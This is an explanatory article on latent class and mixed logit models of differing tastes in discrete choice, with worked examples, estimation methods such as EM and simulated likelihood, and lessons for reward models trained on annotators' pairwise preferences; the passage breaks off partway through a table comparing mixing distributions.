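# Latent class and mixed logit models of differing tastes, and their lessons for reward models

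## What goes wrong when people with different tastes share one choice model?

Discrete choice models describe statistically how people pick one option from a finite set, such as a way of getting to work or a brand of coffee. Transport planners use them to forecast how many commuters a new rail line will attract, and marketing researchers use them to forecast sales of products not yet on sale. The simplest versions assume that everybody weighs the options in the same way, apart from random differences. People's tastes plainly vary more than that, and over about four decades economists and marketing researchers have built three main tools to account for the variation. The latent class logit sorts people into a few groups, each with its own set of tastes. The mixed logit lets tastes vary continuously over the population. Hierarchical Bayes estimation infers each person's tastes together with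 the population's.

The same problem has turned up in the training of language models. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual reward model uses one scoring rule for all annotators, with a formula that economists have used since the 1970s.

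### Random utility and the logit

A random utility model describes a person who always picks the option with the highest utility, while the analyst sees only part of what makes up that utility. Train (2009), in *Logit*, a chapter of his textbook on choice models, writes the utility of option i as

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where the researcher knows Vᵢ up to some parameters and treats εᵢ as random. The randomness is a statement about the analyst's ignorance. The Nobel Prize (2018) website's background paper on the 2000 economics award, which Daniel McFadden shared for his work on discrete choice, contrasts this with the older view in psychology, on which a person's behaviour is itself a matter of chance.

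Analysts usually make V a weighted sum, V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the option's attributes (for a bus, its fare and travel time) and the β's are the person's taste coefficients. Conjoint analysts, who survey how people trade off a product's features, call these coefficients part-worths. Utility has no natural unit, so a coefficient's size is meaningful only relative to the random part of utility. If the random part doubles while tastes stay the same, every estimated coefficient halves. This relative size is called scale.

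To turn utilities into probabilities the analyst must assume a distribution for ε. The logit follows from independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The derivation goes like this. Suppose that the random part of option i happens to equal t. Option i then beats option j if εⱼ falls below t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. Because the draws are independent, the probability that option i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Averaging the product over the values that t can take gives an integral with an exact solution:

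P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its V. Train recounts that McFadden also proved the converse, that logit choice probabilities imply Gumbel errors within this setup.

With only two options, the formula becomes P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂))), the logistic function of the difference in utility. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 for ranking players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. In their version, each object has a strength γ and beats another with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂), which is the same logit if V = log γ. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains how reward models build on this. A neural network computes a score r from the question and answer together, r replaces V, and training adjusts the network until the logistic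 function of the score differences fits the annotators' choices. The model has no list of attributes or explicit β's, but if annotators care about an answer's length or caution, the network still has to learn a trade-off between such things, and it learns the same one for everybody.

Choice data can be revealed or stated. Revealed choices are ones people made with their own money or time, such as supermarket purchases. Stated choices come from surveys in which people pick between options. *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* (Brownstone and Train, 1999) used a stated-choice survey about vehicles, because a new product has no sales records. An annotator's comparisons are also stated choices, since the annotator picks between two answers and often has no use for either.

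### The red bus and the blue bus

In a logit model, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), because the denominators cancel. The odds between the two therefore don't depend on what other options are available. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It makes the logit easy to estimate, but people's choices often violate it.

The standard counterexample, from TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, concerns travellers who can take a car, a blue bus or a red bus, where the two buses offer exactly the same service. Suppose that before the red bus was added, half of all travellers drove and half took the blue bus. In a logit model, the odds of car against blue bus stay at one to one after the red bus is added, and the two buses get equal shares, so each option ends up with a third. The model therefore predicts that adding an identical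 bus of another colour cuts driving from 50% to 33%. Common sense suggests that about 50% would still drive and the two buses would share the rest. Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, according to the Nobel Prize paper, and Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this fixed-odds property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

Differences in taste can explain much of the failure. Suppose half the travellers are car people, for whom the car's utility is 4 units higher than any bus's, and the other half are bus people with the opposite preference. Independence from irrelevant alternatives holds for each traveller, because each follows a logit, but it fails for the population. When the red bus arrives, the car's share drops only from 50% to 49%, because the two buses mostly split the bus people. An analyst who fitted a single logit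 to the earlier data would have forecast 33%.

If annotators only compare two answers at a time, their data can't reveal this problem, because no comparison includes a third option. The problem can still do harm, because a developer may well use the finished reward model to choose among many answers.

### Two groups, one coefficient

Choices between pairs have their own problem, which can be shown with a single attribute, the length of an answer. In this example, 70% of the population has a taste coefficient of +2 on length and 30% has −2, so the mean is 0.8. When two answers differ by one unit of length, people in the larger group choose the longer one with probability 88%, and people in the smaller group with probability 12%. The population as a whole therefore chooses the longer answer with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 65%.

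An analyst who pools these choices and fits one logit needs a coefficient that yields 65% at a difference of one unit. The answer is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.652 / 0.348) = 0.63. Nobody in the population has a coefficient of 0.63, and it isn't the mean either. Nor does it stay at 0.63 when the survey shows other pairs:

| Difference in length | Share choosing the longer answer | Coefficient of a single logit |
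|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 59% | 0.75 |
| 1 unit | 65% | 0.63 |
| 2 units | 69% | 0.41 |
| 4 units | 70% | 0.21 |

The tastes are the same in every row, but people follow them more consistently as the difference in length grows. At a difference of four units, nearly everyone follows their group's taste, and the share choosing the longer answer levels off at 70% because the other 30% keep choosing the shorter one. In a logit with a fixed positive coefficient, that share would keep rising towards 100%, so the coefficient has to be smaller to fit a share that stays at 70%. As the difference shrinks towards zero, the pooled coefficient approaches the true mean of 0.8.

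This makes forecasts inaccurate. The coefficient of 0.63 from the one-unit pairs implies that 78% will choose the longer answer when the difference is two units, but the true figure is 69%. If half the pairs in the survey differ by one unit and half by two, the single logit gives a coefficient of about 0.46 and gets both shares wrong. It predicts 61% for the one-unit pairs, where the true share is 65%, and 71% for the two-unit pairs, where the true share is 69%. Collecting more answers of the same sort doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise, and its value still depends on which pairs the survey contained.

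Even the sign of the pooled coefficient can depend on how far apart the paired answers are in length. If the 70% in the example like length only mildly, with a coefficient of +0.5, while the 30% still dislike it at −2, the mean coefficient is −0.25. The pooled coefficient is −0.11 with pairs one unit apart and +0.12 with pairs four units apart. When pairs are close, people with stronger preferences have more influence on the estimate, whereas when pairs are far apart, everyone counts roughly equally and the majority determines the sign. An analyst who reports from such data that "people like longer answers" is reporting a result that depends on which pairs the questionnaire included.

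Even when the pooled sign is right for the majority, as in the first example, a developer who follows the positive coefficient will make answers longer for everyone, including the 30% of users who dislike longer answers as strongly as the others like them. No single coefficient can avoid this, because the two groups want different answers.

When answers differ on several attributes, pooling people's preferences can also produce a cycle. Take three equal groups: one ranks answer A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because scores put the options in order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences,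 lists cyclic preferences and differences between annotators as two separate ways in which the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. Here the differences alone produce the cycle, since each person's preferences are consistent.

### Where the taste differences go

Random utility theory began with differences in taste. Recalling its origins in an Access Magazine article, McFadden describes a population whose tastes form a distribution, with a tipping point where people switch from one option to another. Changing a price moves the tipping point, which changes the share of people on each side. In the logit, however, this whole distribution has to fit into the random part ε, and it doesn't fit well.

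A line of algebra shows why. Write a person's coefficient as β + δ, where β is the population mean and δ is that person's departure from it. Then

U = βx + (δx + ε)

and a single logit treats everything in the brackets as noise. The derivation above needs noise that is independent from option to option and equally large for all of them. But δx grows with the amount of the attribute, which is why the pooled coefficient changed with the difference in length. It also takes similar values for similar options, which is why the red bus took its riders from the blue bus and hardly any from the car. And it comes back every time the same person chooses, because δ belongs to the person.

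That last feature is the most useful to an analyst. A uniform population would also produce a share of 65% at one unit if everybody had a coefficient of 0.63 and chose rather noisily. With comparisons only at that distance, an analyst needs at least two choices per person to tell the two populations apart. In the uniform population, 45% of people would pick the longer answer in one comparison and the shorter in the other. In the divided population only 21% would, because most people have a clear preference and choose accordingly. The analyst therefore needs panel data, meaning several choices by each person and an identifier that links them. If a table of comparisons omits annotator identifiers, this information cannot be recovered from it.

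Analysts can also measure differences directly by letting the coefficients depend on age, sex or income. This is easy and often worth doing, but it captures only the differences that follow those traits, and two people of the same age and income may still disagree about long answers. *Modeling Heterogeneity*, a set of lecture slides from NYU Stern, separates observable differences between choosers from unobservable ones and calls the plain logit "insufficiently heterogeneous". The slides describe two ways to model variation in tastes: as discrete, which leads to latent classes, or as continuous, which leads to mixed models.

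### From one logit to many

McFadden introduced his logit model in a Berkeley working paper of November 1972, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which was published in 1974. Other researchers soon tried to relax its assumptions. In 1978, Wise and Hausman proposed a model with normally distributed errors that allowed for differing preferences. In 1980, two pairs of researchers (Boyd and Mellman, and Cardell and Dunbar) introduced the mixed logit, which averages choice probabilities over the distribution of tastes. Analysts generally have to approximate these averages by simulation.

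Marketing researchers had a more pressing reason to care, since a firm that knows how its customers' tastes differ can sell them different products. Wagner Kamakura and Gary Russell brought the latent class logit into marketing in 1989. In the mid-1990s, hierarchical Bayes papers by Greg Allenby, Peter Lenk, Peter Rossi and others made it practical to estimate the tastes of single households. Allenby and Rossi still complained in 1999, in a passage quoted in the NYU Stern slides, that economists tended to regard heterogeneity as a statistical nuisance.

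McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their definition of the mixed logit includes the latent class logit, in which tastes take only finitely many values. They acknowledged that the theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to choose and doesn't ensure that the data can identify that distribution.

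## How does a latent class logit sort people into classes?

An analyst who fits a latent class logit doesn't see which group, or class, each person belongs to. The analyst uses people's choices to estimate each class's coefficients, its share of the population, and each person's probability of belonging to it. The analyst sets the number of classes before each fit, then compares fits with different numbers of classes.

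Hensher, Rose and Greene (2015) describe the tradeoff in using classes in their textbook chapter *Latent class models*. A handful of classes can only approximate tastes that vary continuously, but the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes.

### One class for all of a person's choices

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values under which the observed choices are most probable. Take a shopper who buys the same kind of product several times, and suppose for the moment that the analyst knows her class, s. Each purchase then follows a logit with that class's coefficients, and the probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of the single purchases. Since the analyst doesn't know her class, the next step is to average these products over the classes, weighting each class by its share πₛ:

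Lₙ = Σₛ πₛ Πₜ P(yₙₜ | s)

Here yₙₜ is what person n chose on occasion t, and P(yₙₜ | s) is the logit probability of that choice in class s. Summing ln Lₙ over all people gives the log likelihood of the sample.

The product stands inside the sum because a person belongs to the same class on every occasion. If the analyst puts the sum inside the product, the formula describes shoppers who draw a new class before each purchase. Suppose that 60% of shoppers belong to a class that buys brand A with probability 0.8 and brand B otherwise, and that the other 40% buy A with probability 0.3. Over three purchases, the two formulas imply quite different populations:

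| Purchases of A out of three | One class per person | New class for each purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 22% |
| 2 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 23% | 29% |
| 0 | 14% | 6% |

In the right-hand column, every purchase is A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, whatever the shopper bought before. A single class that buys A 60% of the time would produce the same column. An analyst who assigns each choice to a class separately therefore can't tell two classes from one in these data, however many shoppers there are. Where prices and other attributes vary, the analyst still has some evidence of the classes, as in the example of answer length, but loses the evidence from repeated choices.

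The correct formula assumes that a person's choices are independent given her class. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, call this assumption "possibly strong" for surveys in which one person answers a series of questions. If a respondent gets into the habit of ticking the same option, the model may treat her consistency as evidence of her tastes.

### Working out one person's class

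Once the analyst has estimates of the shares and coefficients, Bayes' rule turns a person's choices into a probability of belonging to each class, the posterior:

Posterior of class s = πₛ Πₜ P(yₙₜ | s) / Lₙ

Suppose a shopper from the example buys A, A and then B. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0768 for the first class and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0252 for the second. These add up to 0.102, so the posterior probability that she belongs to the first class is 0.0768 / 0.102, or about 0.75, up from 0.6 before she bought anything.

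Each purchase of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first class by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, and each purchase of B multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Three purchases of A would have brought the posterior to 0.97. Most people's posteriors end up close to 0 or 1 when the record is long, but after three purchases many people's class is still uncertain.

Analysts often then assign each person to her most probable class. This helps in describing the classes, but it treats the shopper with a posterior of 0.75 as a certain member of the first class. It can also distort class sizes. If every person had a 20% chance of belonging to one class and an 80% chance of belonging to another, the smaller class would make up a fifth of the population, but this rule would assign no one to it.

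### Store brands, price and a new diet product

Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, used supermarket checkout records (scanner data) to study one product category in which national brands competed with stores' own brands (private labels). Marketing researchers had been inferring which brands compete from how often shoppers switched between them, typically without accounting for the prices that drove the switching. Kamakura and Russell let classes differ in brand preference and price sensitivity, so one set of estimates accounts for switching and the effects of prices.

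The link between the two is easy to write down. Within a class, a logit governs choices, and buyers who leave a brand spread over the others in proportion to their shares in that class. The effect of brand k's price on brand j's share of the whole market is then

−Σₛ πₛ βₛ Pⱼₛ Pₖₛ

where βₛ is the class's price coefficient, a negative number, and Pⱼₛ is brand j's share within the class. Two brands compete closely if the same classes buy both of them, and more closely still if those classes care about price. A private label with a big following in a price-sensitive class is a threat to the national brands that this class also buys, and hardly any threat to the rest.

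*A Segment-Level Model of Category Volume and Brand Choice* (1996), a later scanner study of paper towels, illustrates such classes. It classified about 71% of households as brand switchers and needed five classes to describe them. Two of the largest were very sensitive to price, and private labels dominated both, with a share of about 30%. Even among households loyal to one brand, fewer than one in ten were insensitive to price.

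*Market Segmentation with Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen, 1995) extended the latent class logit to choice experiments. In older conjoint surveys, people rated products one by one, so analysts could estimate each person's part-worths and then cluster them. When respondents only pick their favourites, their answers give too little information for this, and most analysts had fitted a single logit to everyone. The latent class logit let analysts estimate differences in taste without asking anyone more questions.

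Their data came from a food manufacturer, given the pseudonym Beta, that was about to launch a healthier diet product. Interviewers in shopping malls showed 600 people 16 imaginary store shelves each. Every shelf held the same eight products at varying prices: the new one, Beta's two existing products, four from a national rival and a cheap local brand. The researchers found four classes in the 9,600 choices and named each after its members' favourite.

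| Class | Share of people | Price coefficient | Probability of choosing the new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 24.2% | −0.63 | 60% |
| Diet | 34.5% | −1.33 | 41% |
| Regular | 34.5% | −1.77 | 19% |
| Local | 6.8% | −2.83 | 13% |
| Everyone in a single logit | 100% | −1.32 | 36% |

The single logit is about right on the new product's overall share but wrong on where its buyers come from. For a rough measure of this, we can put average prices into both sets of estimates and then remove the new product. In the single logit, 21% of its buyers would switch to Beta's existing diet product. In the four-class model, 38% would, because the new product's keenest buyers already like Beta. A manager would want to know this before the launch, since those sales are partly taken from Beta itself.

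With 16 choices from each person, nearly all the posterior class probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Assigning each person to their most probable class gave class sizes within half a percentage point of the estimated ones.

DeSarbo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort people into four groups by how often each had picked each brand, and then fitting a separate logit to each group. The price coefficients were almost equal, between −1.09 and −1.16, and they concluded that the latent classes were far better. A single logit is a special case of four separate ones, so four well-fitted logits can never fit the same choices worse than one does. Yet the log likelihood they report for the K-means groups, −17,474.7, is below the single logit's −17,391.7. Perhaps they computed it in some other way, but the figure is hard to accept as it stands,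 and the comparison is weak evidence against clustering first and fitting afterwards. The four-class model's log likelihood of −14,586.3 is a large improvement on the single logit's, but it measures fit to the same choices that produced the estimates, and the survey had set none aside for testing predictions.

### Shares that depend on the person

In Kamakura and Russell's model, every household starts with the same class probabilities, and only its purchases set it apart. A membership model lets these starting probabilities depend on personal characteristics, usually through a second logit:

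πₙₛ = exp(γₛzₙ) / Σₗ exp(γₗzₙ)

The vector zₙ lists the characteristics of person n, such as income and sex, and γₛ contains the weights on those characteristics for class s. Because only differences between classes matter, the analyst sets one class's weights to zero and interprets the others relative to that class. πₙₛ replaces πₛ in the likelihood and the posterior. The analyst can then use characteristics to infer something about the tastes of people who haven't made any choices yet.

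Bhat (1997), in *An Endogenous Segmentation Mode Choice Model with an Application to Intercity Travel*, considered the version with constant class shares "of limited value", because the point of segmenting a market is to connect tastes with observable traits. His data covered 3,593 business travellers who went between Toronto and Montreal by car, train or plane. He had only one trip per person, so the product in the likelihood has a single term, and the data can't show whether a traveller chooses consistently across trips. Any evidence for classes has to come from the travellers' characteristics and from how their choices respond to fares and travel times.

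He found three classes. The largest, with 49% of travellers, mostly drove, and the next, with 39%, mostly flew. The remaining 12% took the train four times out of five. Travelling at a weekend multiplied the odds of belonging to the train class rather than the flying class by about 4.6, and being a woman multiplied them by about 2.6.

Dividing the coefficient on travel time by the one on cost gives the value each class puts on an hour in the vehicle: 26 Canadian dollars for the drivers, 237 for the flyers and about one for the train class. The ordering makes sense, but the last two estimates are very unreliable because the flyers' cost coefficient and the train class's time coefficient are both statistically indistinguishable from zero.

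An alternative to latent classes is to divide travellers by their characteristics beforehand and fit a logit to each group. Splitting each of Bhat's five characteristics in two would make 32 groups of about 110 travellers each. He tried coarser divisions, and the best of these used nine groups defined by income and distance. It fitted slightly worse than the three-class model, even though it had 156 parameters rather than 36. In most of the groups, the cost coefficient also had the wrong sign, which would mean that travellers preferred to pay more.

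The characteristics used to sort people into classes can include motives as well as demographics. In *Understanding Heterogeneous Preferences in Random Utility Models*, Boxall and Adamowicz (1999) asked 620 visitors to wilderness parks in Canada why they go into the backcountry. They condensed responses to 20 statements into scores for four motives: challenge and freedom, nature, company, and escape from routine. The model uses these scores, along with whether a person usually takes short trips, to calculate the class probabilities. The visitors also made 4,892 choices between parks that differed in fees, crowding, development, campsites and the chance of being let in.

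A single logit fitted to all visitors suggested that they want a high chance of entry. In the four-class model, visitors in two classes wanted a high chance, while those in the other two preferred parks that turn more people away, presumably because such parks are emptier. These opposite tastes had partly cancelled out in the single logit's coefficient.

However, Boxall and Adamowicz's log likelihood averages over the classes separately for each choice. It treats a visitor's eight or so answers as if they came from different people with the same motives, so consistency across the answers doesn't help to separate the classes. They also assigned each visitor to the most probable class based on characteristics alone, which left one of the four classes with 0.8% of the sample, or about five people. That figure is weak evidence of how common the class's tastes are, for the reason given above.

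A membership model adds more when the available characteristics predict tastes well. In the diet product study, attitudes to health and fitness differed clearly between the classes but demographics differed only weakly, so a membership model based on age and income would have added little.

### Expectation-maximization

If the analyst knew everyone's class, they could easily estimate the model by fitting an ordinary logit for each class. Expectation-maximization (EM) uses each person's posterior class probabilities in place of the unknown classes. For the latent class logit, it works as follows.

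1. Choose starting values for the shares and for each class's coefficients.
2. Compute every person's posterior for every class from the current values. This is the expectation step.
3. For each class, fit an ordinary logit to all the choices of all the people, weighting each person by her posterior for that class. Set each class's new share to the average of its posteriors, or, with a membership model, fit the membership logit with the posteriors as the outcome. This is the maximization step.
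4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the log likelihood hardly rises any more.

To apply the procedure to the shopping example, suppose the analyst has a very large sample from that population, with three purchases from each shopper. The analyst starts by guessing that the classes are equally large and buy A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Share of first class | Its probability of A | Second class's probability of A |
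|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After 1 round | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| After 6 rounds | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In the first round, shoppers who bought A three times get a posterior of 0.77 for the first class, and those who never bought it get 0.23. The weighted fit then moves the two classes' estimates further apart, which pushes the next posteriors closer to 0 or 1. Most of the movement comes early, but the share is still at 0.56 after six rounds and takes many more to reach 0.60.

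Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin proved in 1977 that no round of EM can lower the log likelihood. General-purpose optimisers, which follow the slope of the likelihood upwards, don't have this guarantee. Bhat ran one five times for each number of classes. It converged three times with two classes, twice with three and never with four, and some of the failed runs continued without improving the fit. EM was stable in his trials but became very slow near the end. He settled on running a few rounds of EM and then the optimiser, which is fast and reliable when it starts near the maximum.

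### Local optima and swapped labels

EM raises the log likelihood at each step, but it may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Unlike an ordinary logit, whose log likelihood has a single peak, a latent class logit can have several, and the starting values determine which one EM reaches. Suppose a market has three real groups and the analyst fits two classes. One solution may merge the first group with the second, and another may merge the second with the third. Each can fit better than any similar set of estimates, so EM will stay at whichever one it reaches.

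If all classes start with identical coefficients, each person's choices are equally likely under every class, so everyone's posterior class probabilities equal the starting shares. The weighted logits then give every class the same coefficients, and the procedure stops at once with the pooled estimates. Bhat therefore recommends slightly changing at least one coefficient in one class before starting.

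Researchers usually guard against the others by running the estimation from many different starting values and keeping the solution with the highest log likelihood. Greene and Hensher describe good starting values as "crucial". If many scattered starts reach the same best solution, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the solution is the global maximum. Agreement between runs that all start near the pooled estimates is weaker evidence, since they may all be converging to the same local maximum.

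Different runs can also produce the same solution with the classes in a different order, because the likelihood doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered. In the shopping example, the class with a share of 0.6 that buys A with probability 0.8 could be first or second, and the probability of every set of purchases would be the same. Three classes can be ordered in six ways and four classes in 24, but this causes no problem for a single fit.

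Switched labels cause problems when an analyst combines several fits, for example to see how much the estimates vary between resampled data sets. If the labels have switched in half of the runs, the average probability of buying A is 0.55 for both classes, which describes neither class. The analyst has to match up the classes before combining or comparing fits. DeSarbo and colleagues did this when they compared their latent classes with the K-means groups. With the labels matched as well as possible, the two methods put 57% of people in the same class, compared with roughly a quarter expected by chance.

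### Why individual estimates stay between the classes

Greene and Hensher also use the posteriors to estimate each person's own tastes, by averaging the class coefficients with that person's posteriors as weights. If the two classes in the earlier example of answer length have coefficients of +2 and −2, a person with a posterior of 0.75 for the first class has an estimated coefficient of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = +1.

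A weighted average of the class estimates always lies in the region between them, called their convex hull, because the weights are never negative and add up to one. With two classes this region is the line segment that joins them, and with three it is a triangle. If the highest class estimate for the coefficient on length is +2, a person whose true coefficient is +5 can get an estimate of +2 at most. More data from this person can't raise the estimate above +2, because they only push the posterior probability of the +2 class towards 1.

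With several attributes, the limit also restricts which combinations of tastes the estimates can express. Greene and Hensher fitted three classes to the choices of 274 New Zealand drivers between types of road. The class that most disliked having other cars close behind (a coefficient of −0.031) cared least about the cost of the trip (−0.074), and the class that cared most about cost (−0.245) hardly minded being tailgated (−0.004). Each driver's estimate is a weighted average of the three classes' coefficients, so it can't show a strong dislike of both. The closer the estimate comes to −0.245 on cost, the closer it has to come to −0.004 on tailgating. A plot of the 274 individual estimates would show a neat trade-off between the two dislikes, but much of that neatness could come from averaging over only three classes.

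Adding classes enlarges the region, but each new class adds a full set of coefficients to estimate from the same choices. Hensher and colleagues mention an alternative, a latent class model in which tastes also vary continuously within each class.

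## How does a mixed logit describe tastes that vary continuously?

A mixed logit usually treats each person's taste coefficients as a draw from a continuous distribution over the population, called the mixing distribution, instead of dividing people into classes. The analyst estimates the parameters of that distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. Each person's choices still follow an ordinary logit, given that person's coefficients.

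To find the probability that a randomly selected person chooses option i, the analyst averages the logit formula over the mixing distribution:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)] f(β | θ) dβ

Here β·xᵢ is the weighted sum of option i's attributes, f is the density of the mixing distribution and θ stands for its parameters. Suppose the coefficient on an answer's length is normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.8, roughly the same as in the earlier population with groups at +2 and −2. When two answers differ by one unit of length, the integral gives the longer one a share of 63%, compared with 65% in the two-group population.

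With panel data, the product over a person's choices goes inside the integral, for the same reason that it went inside the sum over classes:

Lₙ = ∫ [Πₜ P(yₙₜ | β)] f(β | θ) dβ

The mixed logit can also handle the red bus/blue bus problem if the analyst adds an attribute that equals one for every bus and zero for the car, and lets its coefficient vary across people.

### Maximum simulated likelihood

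With a normal mixing distribution, the integral has no exact solution. Analysts approximate it by averaging over simulated people, as follows.

1. For each person in the data, draw R random numbers z from a standard normal distribution (R sets of numbers if several coefficients vary). Choose starting values for the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.
2. Turn each number into a coefficient, β = μ + σz.
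3. For each coefficient, compute the logit probability of every choice the person made and multiply these probabilities.
4. Average the R products, take the logarithm and add up the results over all people. This is the simulated log likelihood.
5. Change μ and σ so as to raise it, and go back to step 2 until no change raises it any further.

The formulas in *Mixed Logit Models* (2014), a set of lecture slides, follow the same order, taking the product over choices before averaging over draws. The analyst keeps the random numbers from step 1 fixed throughout. If the analyst drew new ones in each round, the simulated log likelihood would change even when μ and σ did not, and the optimiser would accept some parameter values only because their draws were lucky.

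Take an annotator who made three comparisons between answers one unit apart in length and picked the longer, the longer and then the shorter. With μ = 0.8, σ = 1.8 and five draws, the calculation looks like this:

| z | Coefficient | Probability of picking the longer answer | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.36 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.144 |
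| 0.7 | 2.06 | 0.89 | 0.089 |
| 1.5 | 3.50 | 0.97 | 0.028 |

The average of the last column is 0.085, close to the integral's exact value of 0.087. Five independent draws are usually less accurate, with a typical error of about a quarter of the true value.

### Why the number and type of draws matter

Averaged over many repetitions, the simulated probability is right but its logarithm is too low, because the logarithm falls more steeply below the true value than it rises above it. With 100 independent draws for each person, the total log likelihood for a thousand annotators with records like the one above would be about 1.5 points too low. This bias disappears if σ is zero, because every draw then gives the same product. Too few draws therefore push the estimates towards less variation in taste than there really is.

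The analyst needs more draws when an annotator's record is long. If the annotator had made 16 comparisons and picked the longer answer in 11 of them, only a narrow range of coefficients would make her record at all likely. Most draws would fall outside that range and contribute almost nothing, so the analyst would need nearly five times as many for the same relative precision.

*The Mixed Logit Model* (Hensher and Greene, 2002) estimates the model with different numbers of draws, using data on the 274 New Zealand drivers whom Hensher and Greene had also sorted into three classes. Each driver chose between three roads 16 times. In the runs below, the coefficient on travel time follows a lognormal distribution and all the others are the same for everybody. The last column shows the average value of an hour saved, which is the mean time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient.

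| Draws per driver | Standard deviation of the log time coefficient | Log likelihood | Mean value of an hour (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.06 | −4,013.9 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 2.08 | −4,012.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −4,008.7 | 8.4 |
| 250 | 2.32 | −4,007.0 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.31 | −4,007.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | −4,007.1 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.25 | −4,007.1 | 4.4 |

Hensher and Greene concluded that the results settle down after 250 draws. The log likelihood does, but the mean value of an hour falls another 10% between 250 and 2,000 draws. At 100 draws, which they call a good number for simple models, the estimated mean is almost twice the final figure. Their advice to repeat every estimation with several numbers of draws seems more useful than any fixed number.

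They used Halton sequences, because independent random draws would have required even more draws. Independent draws bunch together and leave gaps, whereas a Halton sequence places each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. The sequence for the first coefficient is built on halves and begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. The analyst converts each point into a normal draw by finding the value that has that fraction of the normal distribution below it. The second coefficient gets a sequence built on thirds, the third gets one built on fifths, and so on through the prime numbers.

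Train (2000), in *Halton Sequences for Mixed Logit*, found that 100 Halton draws gave his estimates less simulation error than 1,000 random draws. This agreed with earlier work by Bhat, though Train wanted further checks that the result wasn't "quixotic". Sándor and Train (2004), in *Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models*, then compared independent draws with two types of Halton draws and four types of nets, which are sets of points arranged to fill the space evenly. All six did far better than independent draws, and two of the nets also beat both types of Halton draws.

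Halton sequences work less well when many coefficients vary. The tenth and eleventh coefficients use the primes 29 and 31, so their sequences begin 1/29, 2/29, 3/29 and 1/31, 2/31, 3/31. For the first 28 points the two rise together, so the simulated people who care most about the tenth attribute also care most about the eleventh. Bhat, in *Simulation Estimation of Mixed Discrete Choice Models*, proposed scrambling the sequences to break up such patterns.

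### Choosing the mixing distribution

The analyst must first decide which coefficients should vary. McFadden and Train offer a test that needs only an ordinary logit. After fitting the logit, the analyst averages an attribute over the available options, weighting each option by its choice probability, and adds each option's squared distance from this average to the logit as a new attribute. If the new attribute's coefficient differs significantly from zero, the analyst rejects the assumption that everybody has the same taste. In pairwise comparisons, the new attribute captures the levelling-off in the earlier example, where the longer answer's share stopped rising as the difference in length grew.

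The test misses some populations in which people disagree completely. If half the people have a coefficient of +2 on length and half have −2, their choices split evenly between the two answers in every pair, however much the answers differ in length. With an even split, both answers are equally far from the average, so the new attribute never differs between them and can't explain any choices. Only repeated choices by the same people would reveal the disagreement.

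The analyst then has to choose a distribution for each coefficient that varies, and the normal is a common choice. It is symmetric and has no bounds, so it always implies that some people have positive coefficients and others negative ones. That suits answer length, which some people like and others dislike. In the example, 33% of people dislike length under the normal distribution, close to the true 30%. But 39% of people have coefficients between −1 and +1, where the two-group population has nobody.

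A normal distribution is harder to defend for the coefficients on travel time or price, because it implies that some people prefer slower journeys or higher prices. The lognormal distribution, the exponential of a normal one, allows only positive values. The analyst therefore enters travel time with a minus sign, so that a positive coefficient means people dislike longer journeys. Triangular and uniform distributions are bounded on both sides, but their estimated ranges may still include both positive and negative values.

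Hensher and Greene compared these four for the coefficient on travel time, again with one cost coefficient for everybody:

| Distribution of the time coefficient | Mean value of an hour (dollars) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.7 | 5.4 |
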